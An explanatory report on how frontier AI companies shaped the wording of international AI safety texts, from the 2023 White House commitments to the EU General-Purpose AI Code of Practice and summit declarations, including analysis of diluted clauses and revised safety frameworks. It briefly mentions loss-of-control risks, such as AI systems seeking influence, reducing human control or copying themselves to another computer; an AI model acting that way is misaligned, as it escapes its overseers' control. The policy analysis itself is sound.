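# How AI companies take part in drafting international AI safety texts, and what it does to the wording

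## The texts, the stages of drafting and how influence can be recognised

Since 2023, governments and international bodies have issued a series of texts on how companies should develop advanced AI, including summit declarations, a G7 code of conduct, a treaty, technical standards and a code of practice under European Union law. Several of these texts concern general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. The companies that train the most capable of these models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, are called frontier developers. They have helped to write most of the texts meant to govern them, sometimes by supplying the initial wording and sometimes by threatening not to sign the final version. Whether their involvement made a text more accurate or only weaker depends on the specific wording of its drafts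 and on how much force the text had to begin with.

### The kinds of text

Summit declarations are non-binding statements by governments. The first came out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause serious harm. Officials of the host government usually draft the wording and negotiate it with other delegations. Officials often reuse the vocabulary of these declarations in later texts that are binding.

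Companies have also made their own commitments at summits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, though no law enforces these promises. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, after talks known as the Hiroshima Process. Government negotiators settled the text, and companies follow it voluntarily. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a reporting scheme for the code. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), a growing number of companies use the scheme to report on matters such as risk mitigation.

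The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI on 17 May 2024. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* reports that the negotiators came from those 46 states, the EU and 11 other countries. Companies, civil society groups and academics took part as observers, according to the Council of Europe. The convention is a treaty that will bind the states that ratify it, but it takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. The treaty-register entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories in October 2026 and a single ratification, by the EU. States also have some choice in how they apply the convention to private companies. Norway declared that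 it would apply the main chapters to them, Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures", and the EU said that it would act through its own AI law.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Their joint committee on AI draws most of its members from industry, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The committee is working on standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in courts or schools. These standards were due in the last quarter of 2026. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but EU authorities presume that a product that follows one meets the law.

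The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is also voluntary. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office began writing it in September 2024. It drew comments from more than a thousand participants and went through three published drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all of it, and xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories. Meta has refused to sign.

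### The EU law behind the Code

The Code is voluntary, but it spells out duties that are legally binding under the AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act places two layers of duties on providers, the EU's term for companies that develop an AI model and place it on the market. The first layer applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the firms that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models carry systemic risk.

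The second layer applies to models with systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model by decision. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, according to its summary *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Article 55* also requires them to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail or misbehave.

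These brief provisions do not specify how many tests a provider must run, who runs them or what result should stop a release. The Code exists to fill in such details. A provider can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models is published. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

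As worded, *Article 53* grants a presumption of conformity only for harmonised standards. Adherence to the Code is evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find a breach. Commentators often overstate the effect of signing. Gardhouse and colleagues and *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from early 2025, both say that the Code gives a presumption of conformity.

Even so, signing a code can affect how much a company is fined. The rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission must take a provider's commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. A softer clause in a voluntary document can therefore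 change what a company must do to avoid a fine.

### Where companies enter, and why drafters let them in

Companies can become involved before a draft exists. Officials may take their first wording from policies that companies have already published, and host governments may try out an agenda on companies in preparatory meetings. In standards bodies, company staff can hold committee seats and write clauses themselves. Once a draft circulates, companies send comments. With the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), for example, the chairs invited participants to answer a survey by 30 March 2025. A company may also bypass the drafters and persuade a government to press its request. Signature is the last stage, but the prospect of a refusal can shape the text well before anyone is asked to sign.

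These routes leave very different evidence. Comments on a published draft are the easiest to study, because researchers can compare the draft with the later version, provided that somebody makes the comments public. When the first draft already contains borrowed wording, there is no earlier draft to compare it with, and a conversation between a chief executive and a minister may leave no record. Any count of documented changes will therefore tend to overstate the weight of written comments and understate influence that occurred earlier or in private.

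Drafters want companies involved partly for their expertise. Someone who has never run a large model evaluation will struggle to judge how long one takes, or whether a proposed measurement means anything. Drafters also need to find out what companies will accept, because a voluntary code that no frontier developer signs achieves very little. *Article 56* reflects this in the roles it assigns. The AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations, academics and others "may support the process".

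The Code's drafters also had some leverage. Under the same article, the Commission could impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, so a company that expected those rules to be harsher had a reason to help finish the Code.

Chatham House reports that parts of civil society accused the AI Office and the Code's architects of giving American technology companies privileged access. Others said that the speed and technical difficulty of the work kept people out. Gardhouse and colleagues describe participation in the standards committee as formally open to academics and civil society but limited in practice, often by a lack of money or awareness. These complaints reflect a fear of regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry's influence leads rules to serve the industry instead of the public.

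Companies complained that the Code went too far. Google signed it but warned that it risked slowing AI development in Europe, and Meta's Joel Kaplan called it over-reach. These complaints are only weak evidence against complete capture, because a company gains by calling a rule too strict whether or not it is.

The case for relying on company knowledge also has a limit that both camps tend to overlook. An engineer at a frontier developer may know better than anyone that a certain test takes six weeks, but the engineer's employer has no special expertise in whether the public should wait six weeks for the model, and it has an interest in the answer. Much company input mixes technical knowledge with judgments of this second kind, often in a single sentence.

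### When a change can be attributed to a company

To say that a company changed a text is to make a claim about cause, and the record seldom settles it. Four conditions make the claim worth taking seriously:

1. A dated request from the company exists, and it is older than the change.
2. The wording moved in the direction of the request.
3. It is known who else asked for the same thing, or for the opposite.
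4. Someone has checked rival explanations, such as limits in the parent law.

The third condition matters because companies are rarely alone in what they ask for, yet people who write about lobbying often stop after the second. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes how, during the drafting of the Code, industry generally argued that it should add nothing to the Act's explicit requirements, while civil society groups pushed for stronger measures such as mandatory external assessment. If a draft then moved towards industry's position, a letter from one company would show only that the company was on the winning side, though it would still be worth recording who lost.

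The same dispute shows why the fourth condition is needed. *Article 55* obliges providers to evaluate their models but does not mention evaluators from outside the company. A Commission lawyer could have advised against compulsory external evaluation for that reason, without having read any company's letter. An opponent could reply that the article calls for evaluation that reflects the state of the art, which includes outside testers. When the parent law supports both readings, it permits the change but does not explain why it was made, so company pressure may still have been the cause.

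Even when a change meets all four conditions, that does not prove the company's request caused it. The drafters may have reached the same view on their own, or the company may have asked for something it already knew was coming. Influence can also go undetected when drafters who expect an objection leave a duty out from the start, because there is then no request or change to find. Statistical studies of lobbying success have the same problem on a larger scale. The Code's chairs are best placed to settle the matter, but they signed a confidentiality declaration that prevents them from speaking freely until July 2030 unless the AI Office releases them.

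### Whether a change weakened the duty

The strength of a duty is easier to judge than its origin, because the evidence lies in the words. Four features matter most.

The verb is the first thing to check in the wording. "Will" makes a firm commitment, "best efforts" allows for failure, and "may" imposes no obligation. A strong verb can also govern a weak one. *Article 56* obliges the AI Office to try, since it "shall aim to ensure" that codes contain commitments or measures, with performance indicators "as appropriate".

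Scope is the range of companies, models and risks that the duty covers. The open-source exemption and the threshold of 10^25 operations both limit scope.

The trigger is the event or date that starts the duty. A provider that must report serious incidents "without undue delay" has more room to argue that it reported on time than one that must report within five days.

The last feature is whether an outsider can check compliance. Providers must publish the training summary, but they give the technical documentation only to authorities that request it. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the Code often requires providers to choose measures they consider "appropriate" and to justify the choice. They grant that this helps the rules keep up with the technology, but expect it to lead to differing interpretations and make enforcement harder.

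Dilution is a change that makes a duty weaker, narrower, optional or harder to check without serving its purpose better. A technical correction fixes a provision that was wrong, unworkable or badly aimed, and keeps its purpose. A correction can also weaken a duty, so the two can look the same on a list of deletions. To tell them apart, a reader has to ask what the clause was for.

In an invented example, a first draft reads: "Before release, the provider will have an independent evaluator test every new version of a model for biological-weapons risk, and will publish the full results." On 3 March a company objects in writing. The next draft, dated 2 April, reads: "Before release, the provider will, where appropriate, have an independent evaluator test for biological-weapons risk every new version that took at least a tenth more computation to train than the last version tested. The provider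 will give the full results to the regulator and publish a summary."

| Feature | First draft | Second draft | Effect on strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "will" | "will, where appropriate" | Weaker: the provider decides |
| Scope | Every new version | Versions with a tenth more training computation | Narrower |
| Trigger | Before release | Before release | None |
| Outside check | Public sees full results | Regulator sees full results, public sees a summary | Weaker for the public, and the regulator gains a direct check |

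The clause became weaker in three of four places, but not all three changes work against its purpose, which was to catch dangerous models before release. Sending full results to the regulator is a technical correction, because a reader might learn from them how to get weapons advice out of the model. The computation threshold is probably one too, since it spares trivial updates a full test and an outsider with the training records can verify it. A safety group could fairly object that developers sometimes make a model much more capable with little extra computation, and if that is common, the threshold measures the wrong thing. Adding "where appropriate" is dilution, because it does nothing to find dangerous models and lets the provider skip the evaluator altogether.

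Suppose the company asked for all three changes in its letter, two other developers also wanted "where appropriate", a safety group wanted the plain "will", and a biosecurity institute had independently asked for the full results to stay out of public view. The change on publication is then weak evidence of company influence, because people with no commercial stake wanted it too. The added "where appropriate" is stronger evidence, because it came after the letter and was what the company wanted and the safety group opposed. But if the parent law requires testing without mentioning outside testers, the drafters' lawyers may have insisted on the phrase. One could responsibly write only that the weaker wording matched what three developers had asked for. Minutes showing that the lawyers had no objection to the first draft would make the case for influence much stronger.

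## Company commitments as the first draft of international texts

Borrowed wording is usually hard to trace, but it can be traced in the main texts on frontier AI. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven American companies. Phrases from them reappear in the G7 code three months later, in the pledges that 16 companies made at Seoul in 2024 and, less clearly, in the EU's Code of 2025.

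The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments by AI companies. The companies promised to test their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on major releases, study societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. They intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

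Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) described the safeguards as brokered by the administration, so the companies accepted the wording but did not write it alone. The article also pointed out that the safeguards did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

### How the wording travelled

In the same document, the administration said it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* followed on 30 October. Eight of its eleven actions cover the same subjects as the eight American commitments, in a different order. Some passages are nearly identical. Both texts ask developers to examine offensive cyber capabilities while "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive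 applications".

One verb in the code points to the same source. The code is advice from governments, and most of its sentences set out what organisations "should" do, but the passage on testing reads "organizations commit to devote attention to the following risks". "Commit" suits a company pledge and makes little sense in government guidance. Most likely, someone adapted a pledge and forgot to change the verb.

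In their statement welcoming the code, the G7 (2023) leaders credited the progress made by "relevant ministers". The American government had just negotiated the July commitments with the companies and took part in the G7 talks. That is enough to explain the overlap between the commitments and the code, even if the companies took no part in the talks themselves.

The documents are more specific about later consultation than about consultation on the first text. The G7 governments promised to review the code through "ongoing inclusive multistakeholder consultations", and the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement* makes a similar promise. The governments also promised to develop monitoring tools with the OECD and other stakeholders. Companies helped pilot the OECD reporting framework that followed, which gave them an early look at the questions they would later answer.

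Before the Bletchley summit, the UK Government asked leading developers to describe their policies in nine areas, and seven replied. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces answers the company sent in a letter of 5 October. On 27 October, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), its own paper on the same nine areas.

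The paper credits six of the nine processes to promises leading companies made in July. A seventh, "responsible capability scaling", means deciding in advance which dangerous capabilities will trigger which safeguards. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* said several firms were already doing this. Officials suggested the other two themselves: monitoring for misuse, and auditing training data for material that could make a model dangerous. They had worked with academics and civil society as well as companies, and presented the result as "a potential menu" for companies to choose from.

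The Seoul commitments of May 2024 drew on both the White House commitments and the British paper. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has a paragraph of "current best practices" that lists the eight White House commitments in their original order. The text then adds thresholds and safety frameworks, which resemble the British paper's capability scaling.

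The Seoul text doesn't identify who drafted it. Britain co-hosted the summit and had already published a paper on the same ideas, so it plausibly wrote the first draft. The companies still had to accept every sentence, because the commitments are made in their name. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists other companies that joined later, with additions up to February 2025.

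The EU's drafters had a legal reason to look at these earlier texts. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists four risks that every signatory must assess, "taking into account international approaches" as the AI Act provides. The entry on weapons refers to "lowering the barriers to entry", much as the White House text did, and the entry on cyber-attacks mentions vulnerability discovery and "operational use", which also appear in the White House text. Commitment 1 of the Code requires each signatory to adopt a safety framework, the kind of document the Seoul signatories had promised to publish.

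Two provisions show what happened to the substance along the way.

| Text | External testing | Thresholds and stopping |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | "Internal and external red-teaming" for major releases | None |
| G7, October 2023 | "Independent external testing measures", particularly before deployment | No thresholds, but a general "should not develop or deploy" |
| UK Government, October 2023 | Independent evaluators with time and deep access, all optional | Testable thresholds and preparations to pause, all optional |
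| Seoul text in AGORA, May 2024 | Companies should consider external results "as appropriate" | Thresholds set by each company, with a promise not to go beyond them |
| The Code by Samwald and colleagues, July 2025 | Signatories "will ensure" external evaluation, with two exceptions | Measurable risk tiers, and signatories "will only proceed" if the risk is acceptable |

### External testing before release

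In July 2023 the companies promised red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, with "independent domain experts" for major releases, but only of models more powerful overall than any then available. The companies could choose the experts and decide how much access to give them.

The G7 governments improved the clause by asking for independent testing at several points in a model's life, particularly before deployment. They also weakened it by turning the companies' promise into advice and replacing the White House text's "significant attention" to a list of risks with attention "as appropriate".

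British officials went furthest on substance, writing that outside evaluators need enough time, the ability to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose), access to versions without safety measures, and permission to share their results. Each of these addresses a known problem. For example, a tester who sees only the finished product cannot tell what someone could do with a stolen copy after removing its safeguards.

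The Seoul commitments contain almost none of this detail. The verb in the main clause is weaker: a company's risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". Under another clause, companies are to explain "how, if at all," they involve outsiders, so a company could comply by saying it involves none. The older promise of external red-teaming is still in the list of best practices, but it now covers only "severe and novel threats", where it once covered misuse and societal risks too.

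Some of that caution can be defended. The British paper itself described the market for third-party audits as "nascent", and a strict duty is unworkable if qualified evaluators do not exist. But "as appropriate" frees every company from the duty, including those that could easily find a tester. The Code deals with the shortage more precisely. A signatory must use independent external evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or unless it has searched early and failed to find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The EU wording keeps the purpose of the clause and answers the practical objection, so the Seoul wording looks like dilution on this point.

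### Thresholds and the promise to stop

The White House text set no level of danger at which a company would hold a model back. The idea of setting one came from company policy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) quotes the September 2023 first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company committed to "pause the scaling" or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures could not keep up.

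Under the G7 code's more general version, organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights. This covers more kinds of harm than any company policy, but nobody can check whether an organisation complies, because there is no measure of "substantial" to test against.

British officials wanted thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had crossed one. They also suggested that companies tell governments when a model crossed a threshold and again before deploying it, and that companies prepare in advance to pause training or restrict access.

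At Seoul, the companies committed to the central idea. Each would set thresholds beyond which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", and in the extreme they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. This is the clearest case of a provision becoming stronger from one text to the next. A few developers had begun the practice on their own, and it now covered firms as different as Samsung, Mistral and Zhipu. The scope also widened, from models more powerful than the current frontier to models that "match or exceed" it.

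The checks around the commitment became looser. Companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". The idea of notifying governments when a model crosses a line became a general promise to share more detailed information with trusted actors. The test of agreement between observers became a closing remark that it "should be possible to assess" a breach. Governments could have supplied the missing standard. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 states agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds, but the companies adopted their text without waiting for them.

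The Code restored some of what had been lost. Its risk tiers must be measurable, at least one must lie above the model's current capabilities, and the signatory must justify its choices to the AI Office. But the company still sets the thresholds. In less than two years, self-set thresholds had moved from one developer's policy into a document that affects fines under EU law.

### What the template supplied and what it left out

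On the favourable reading, companies gave officials working practices that the officials could not have devised themselves. In the summer of 2023, few civil servants would have thought to ask whether a model could copy itself to another computer, or to insist that only employees who need model weights have access to them. Both points passed from the July commitments into the G7 code. The warning about defensive uses of cyber capabilities is another example, because it keeps a sensible test from turning into a ban on useful security tools.

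Critics can answer that using company commitments as a template also limited what the texts covered. The American, G7 and Seoul texts contain no rule on who is liable when a model causes harm, no compensation for people who suffer it and no procedure for them to complain. They give no public authority the power to block a release. The G7 code comes closest by referring to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which include access to remedy, but it does not develop the point. It is hard to imagine companies volunteering such duties, and a process that starts from what they have volunteered has no obvious stage for adding them.

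The use of company commitments as a template is a weaker explanation for why the Code also lacks a right to compensation. The Code only fills in duties set by the AI Act, so its drafters could not have created such a right whatever text they started from.

Governments also added topics when they controlled the wording. The three G7 actions without a White House counterpart cover risk-management policies, technical standards, and the handling of data, including privacy and copyright. The British paper added audits of training data. The Seoul text has clauses on internal governance and standards but nothing on training data, although the G7 and British texts of the previous October had both covered it. A focus on severe risks might explain why the Seoul text omits copyright, but not why it omits the British audits, which were meant to remove data that could make models dangerous.

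Governments could add to the list when they were issuing guidance, but some of their additions were missing once companies had to sign. This suggests that the need for signatures constrained governments more than the starting text did, though the omission does not prove that a company objected.

### New items at New Delhi

The company commitments announced at the AI summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 belong to a separate series. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes two voluntary pledges that the Indian government announced and leading developers endorsed. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants, along with Indian firms such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen.

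Under the first pledge, companies will study how people use AI and "generate evidence that supports policymaking", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The second concerns testing models in more languages and cultural settings. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that companies can still choose their own tools and evaluation methods. According to the Asia Group, they are to report progress through the Hiroshima framework, so a G7 scheme is now used to track promises written by others.

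Neither pledge concerns thresholds or a decision to withhold a model. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) credits the language pledge to years of research and advocacy, and calls it clear but non-binding. People outside the companies can evidently get an item onto the list. It may have helped that this one requires little of developers, who want to sell products that work in Hindi or Tamil.

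Company expertise then helped carry out the pledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded in 2023, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which applies multilingual testing to the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of cyber-attacks. The Forum reports emerging evidence that safety measures can work less well outside English. Because the fault may lie in the model or in the finished product's filters, the Forum recommends testing the two separately. An official drafting a pledge would probably not have known to make that distinction.

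### Promises that rest on documents companies can rewrite

The Seoul text leaves most of its content to the companies' own frameworks. To find out what would stop a company from releasing a model, a reader has to look in that company's framework, which the company can change. The signatories openly reserved this right, saying that their approaches "may evolve" and promising to explain the reasons in public updates.

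Zhu examined how twelve developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit used that freedom. Seven of them had issued at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. The study counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, trigger or strength. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75%, weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, about a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision.

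For eight of the pairs, the developer had published some account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn of each material change and its direction. For 252 of 392 changes (64%), they would not. By this measure, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings went undisclosed. In 134 of those 252 cases, the account at least named the general subject. If these count as disclosed, the undisclosed share falls to 30%, and the difference between weakenings and strengthenings nearly disappears.

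Zhu was the only human coder. Versions of Anthropic's Claude model did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and they agreed more closely on whether a commitment had become weaker than on whether the company had announced the change. The 75% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure. Zhu also warns that a company's silence is not evidence of its motive.

Several of the changes affect the two provisions directly:

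- **External testing:** OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". In the next version only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remained, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned this.
- **Thresholds:** Google DeepMind had defined one by AI progress accelerating, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers to "historical rates" and gives no number. The company's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened".
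- **Stopping:** Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models, and said so in its list of changes.

The companies' frameworks also make allowances for competition. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic makes its promise to delay development conditional on having a significant lead over its rivals. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, and Google DeepMind may consider how much risk its model adds to that already posed by competitors' models. The promise the companies made in Seoul in May 2024 has no such exception. Anthropic defended its revision by arguing that unilateral commitments should be achievable in the current environment. This argument has some merit, since one company's pause may not prevent a disaster if its rivals carry on, but that was also true when the companies made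 the Seoul promise.

A company can change even the scope of its framework without changing the version number. By 28 March 2025, Meta had replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with one that omitted the words "match or" from the description of the models covered. The framework therefore no longer covered models that only equal the frontier, although the Seoul definition includes them. xAI revised its framework four times without publishing an account of any revision, which is difficult to reconcile with the promise to give reasons.

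Signatories of the Code have less room for this, because some duties are in the Code itself and remain when a company edits its framework. They must also attach a changelog to every update, "describing how and why" the framework has changed. Zhu considers this too weak, since a few general lines would satisfy it, and proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. The AI Office can already compare versions itself, because signatories must give it unredacted access to each new one within five business days.

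## Company access to the preparation of AI summits and UN reports

Governments issued declarations at the same summits where companies announced their own commitments. Only states and international organisations endorse these declarations. Companies have no formal say over the texts, but they can meet the officials who write them. Some earlier wording has become public for three of the four declarations issued between 2023 and 2026. This wording is enough to date several changes, but no public document links any of those changes to a company.

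### Preparing for Bletchley

Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, representatives of the British prime minister, led the preparations for the Bletchley summit of November 2023. According to the UK government, they began talks with other countries and leading frontier AI developers in early September. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, held a roundtable for civil society groups. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who start technology companies, and he left the government role the week after the summit.

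The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of this preparatory work, counts 24 events. Officials organised some with learned societies and the Alan Turing Institute, and others with business networks such as the trade body techUK. Chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks had their own roundtables. At least one participant warned that complicated rules would favour large firms and expose Britain to regulatory capture. The summary does not identify who held which view, and some views may come from a single person, so readers cannot use it to trace a company's comments into the declaration.

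The best-documented company access came on the second day. Clifford described it to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Ministers from all the participating countries met in one room, while the prime minister and a smaller group of like-minded governments met nine developers in another. The developers were the seven that had made the White House commitments, Mistral, and Elon Musk's company. They made a non-binding agreement to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. This meeting cannot have changed the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had issued the day before. If developers influenced the declaration, they did so in the talks that began in September.

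Civil society groups attended too, and the government published a list of them. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) told leaders and company executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". Many other groups were not invited. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) announced an open letter that more than 100 organisations sent the prime minister on 30 October. The Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group helped coordinate it, and Computer Weekly names Amnesty International and Mozilla among the signatories. In passages quoted by UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, the signatories called the summit "a closed-door event" preoccupied with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

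Emran Mian, a senior official, told the MPs that the supposed split between groups worried about present harms and companies worried about extinction was "massively oversold". Clifford added that one session had opened with a demonstration of bias, in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class.

The letter could hardly have affected the wording, because it came too late. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported for Bloomberg, in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, that officials aimed to settle the text by 25 October. The declaration does mention the subjects the groups cared about most, including housing, employment, bias and privacy, and describes such issues as "critically important", but its agenda for joint work covers only "frontier AI risk".

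### The Bletchley draft and the final declaration

No full draft of the declaration is public, but Milligan and Deutsch quoted parts of a version dated 16 October. Those parts can be compared with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final declaration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principle | AI "must be" safe and human-centric | AI "should be" safe and human-centric | Weaker |
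| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most significant capabilities" | Little change |
| Loss of control | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Vaguer |
| Developers' responsibility | "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | The same, "including through systems for safety testing, through evaluations" | More specific |
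| Measuring risk | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" | Weaker |

Most of these changes soften the text, but the one that matters most to companies strengthens it, because the final declaration states that developers' responsibility includes testing and evaluation. This may be a smaller change than it appears, since the journalists quoted only extracts from the draft, which could have mentioned testing elsewhere.

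Only the European Commission's requests were reported. It wanted the text to fit the EU's AI legislation and to address both cyber-attacks and loss of control. The final wording on control is vaguer than the draft, so presumably someone else wanted it vaguer.

Clifford would not describe the negotiations, but he named three issues on which big questions remained: whether developers should release powerful models openly, how much the word "safety" should cover, and what to do for countries that use AI but cannot afford to build it. Any of these could have produced cautious wording in a text that both the United States and China had to accept. A company might also have asked for "appropriate" in place of "clear", but no such request is public, so the claim that a company caused the change fails the first of the four conditions for attributing a change.

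Freedom-of-information requests have not shown who asked for what. When the Scottish Government published its *Correspondence relating to the UK Government's AI safety summit*, it withheld some material under exemptions that cover official advice, frank exchanges of views and draft documents. Papers of these kinds are the most likely to contain companies' requests. Sponsorship is less likely to explain companies' access at Bletchley, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology alone spent £27.7 million on the summit, according to its *Cost of the AI Safety Summit* (2024).

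### From Seoul to Paris

Much less is known about the Seoul Declaration of May 2024. A week before the summit, Donelan discussed it with more than 50 senior business representatives at an event hosted by techUK (2024). The organisers presented this as a chance to share hopes and expectations. No earlier draft is public, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether the meeting or anything else changed the text. Governments promised shared risk thresholds at Seoul and hoped to have proposals for them ready by the next summit, in Paris.

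France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair. Its chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer's article *Leaked*, which published the full draft statement of 30 January. The draft does not mention thresholds. Its concrete projects are a platform for public-interest AI and observatories to study AI's effects on energy and jobs.

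An early draft seen by the regulatory news service MLex included a clause that would have created a check on companies. It referred to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final statement, governments only "note" those commitments. They also dropped the mention of the work of the network of national AI safety institutes. The weaker wording on commitments was already in the draft of 30 January, so the change came before the last days of negotiation.

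Removing the monitoring diluted the statement. Governments still recognise the companies' promises in it, but no longer say they will check whether the companies keep them. Companies stood to gain from this, as did the governments that would have had to do the monitoring. An organiser who saw no evidence of catastrophic risk had little reason to insist on monitoring.

Other parts of the statement fit company interests less well. The January draft listed "avoiding market concentration" as a priority, which the largest developers had no obvious reason to want. The late cuts also went beyond safety. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February that the documents also appeared to scale back ambitions on human rights, job protection and the environment.

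Civil society organisations wanted different things from the Paris summit. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Transformer that the draft statement was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy non-profit, also wanted stronger action on large-scale risks but welcomed the energy observatory, which matched recommendations from a consultation before the summit. That match is better evidence of influence than anything available for the companies, though the organisers may have planned an observatory anyway. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders was pleased that the final statement mentioned the integrity of information, but found no concrete measures to protect it.

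Companies' access to the British government around this time is better documented. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) draws on documents released under freedom-of-information law. On 10 February, the first day of the summit, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, met separately with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kyle and Anthropic's Dario Amodei discussed the Paris summit and the direction of future summits. Clifford, by then the government's AI adviser, joined the OpenAI and Google DeepMind meetings.

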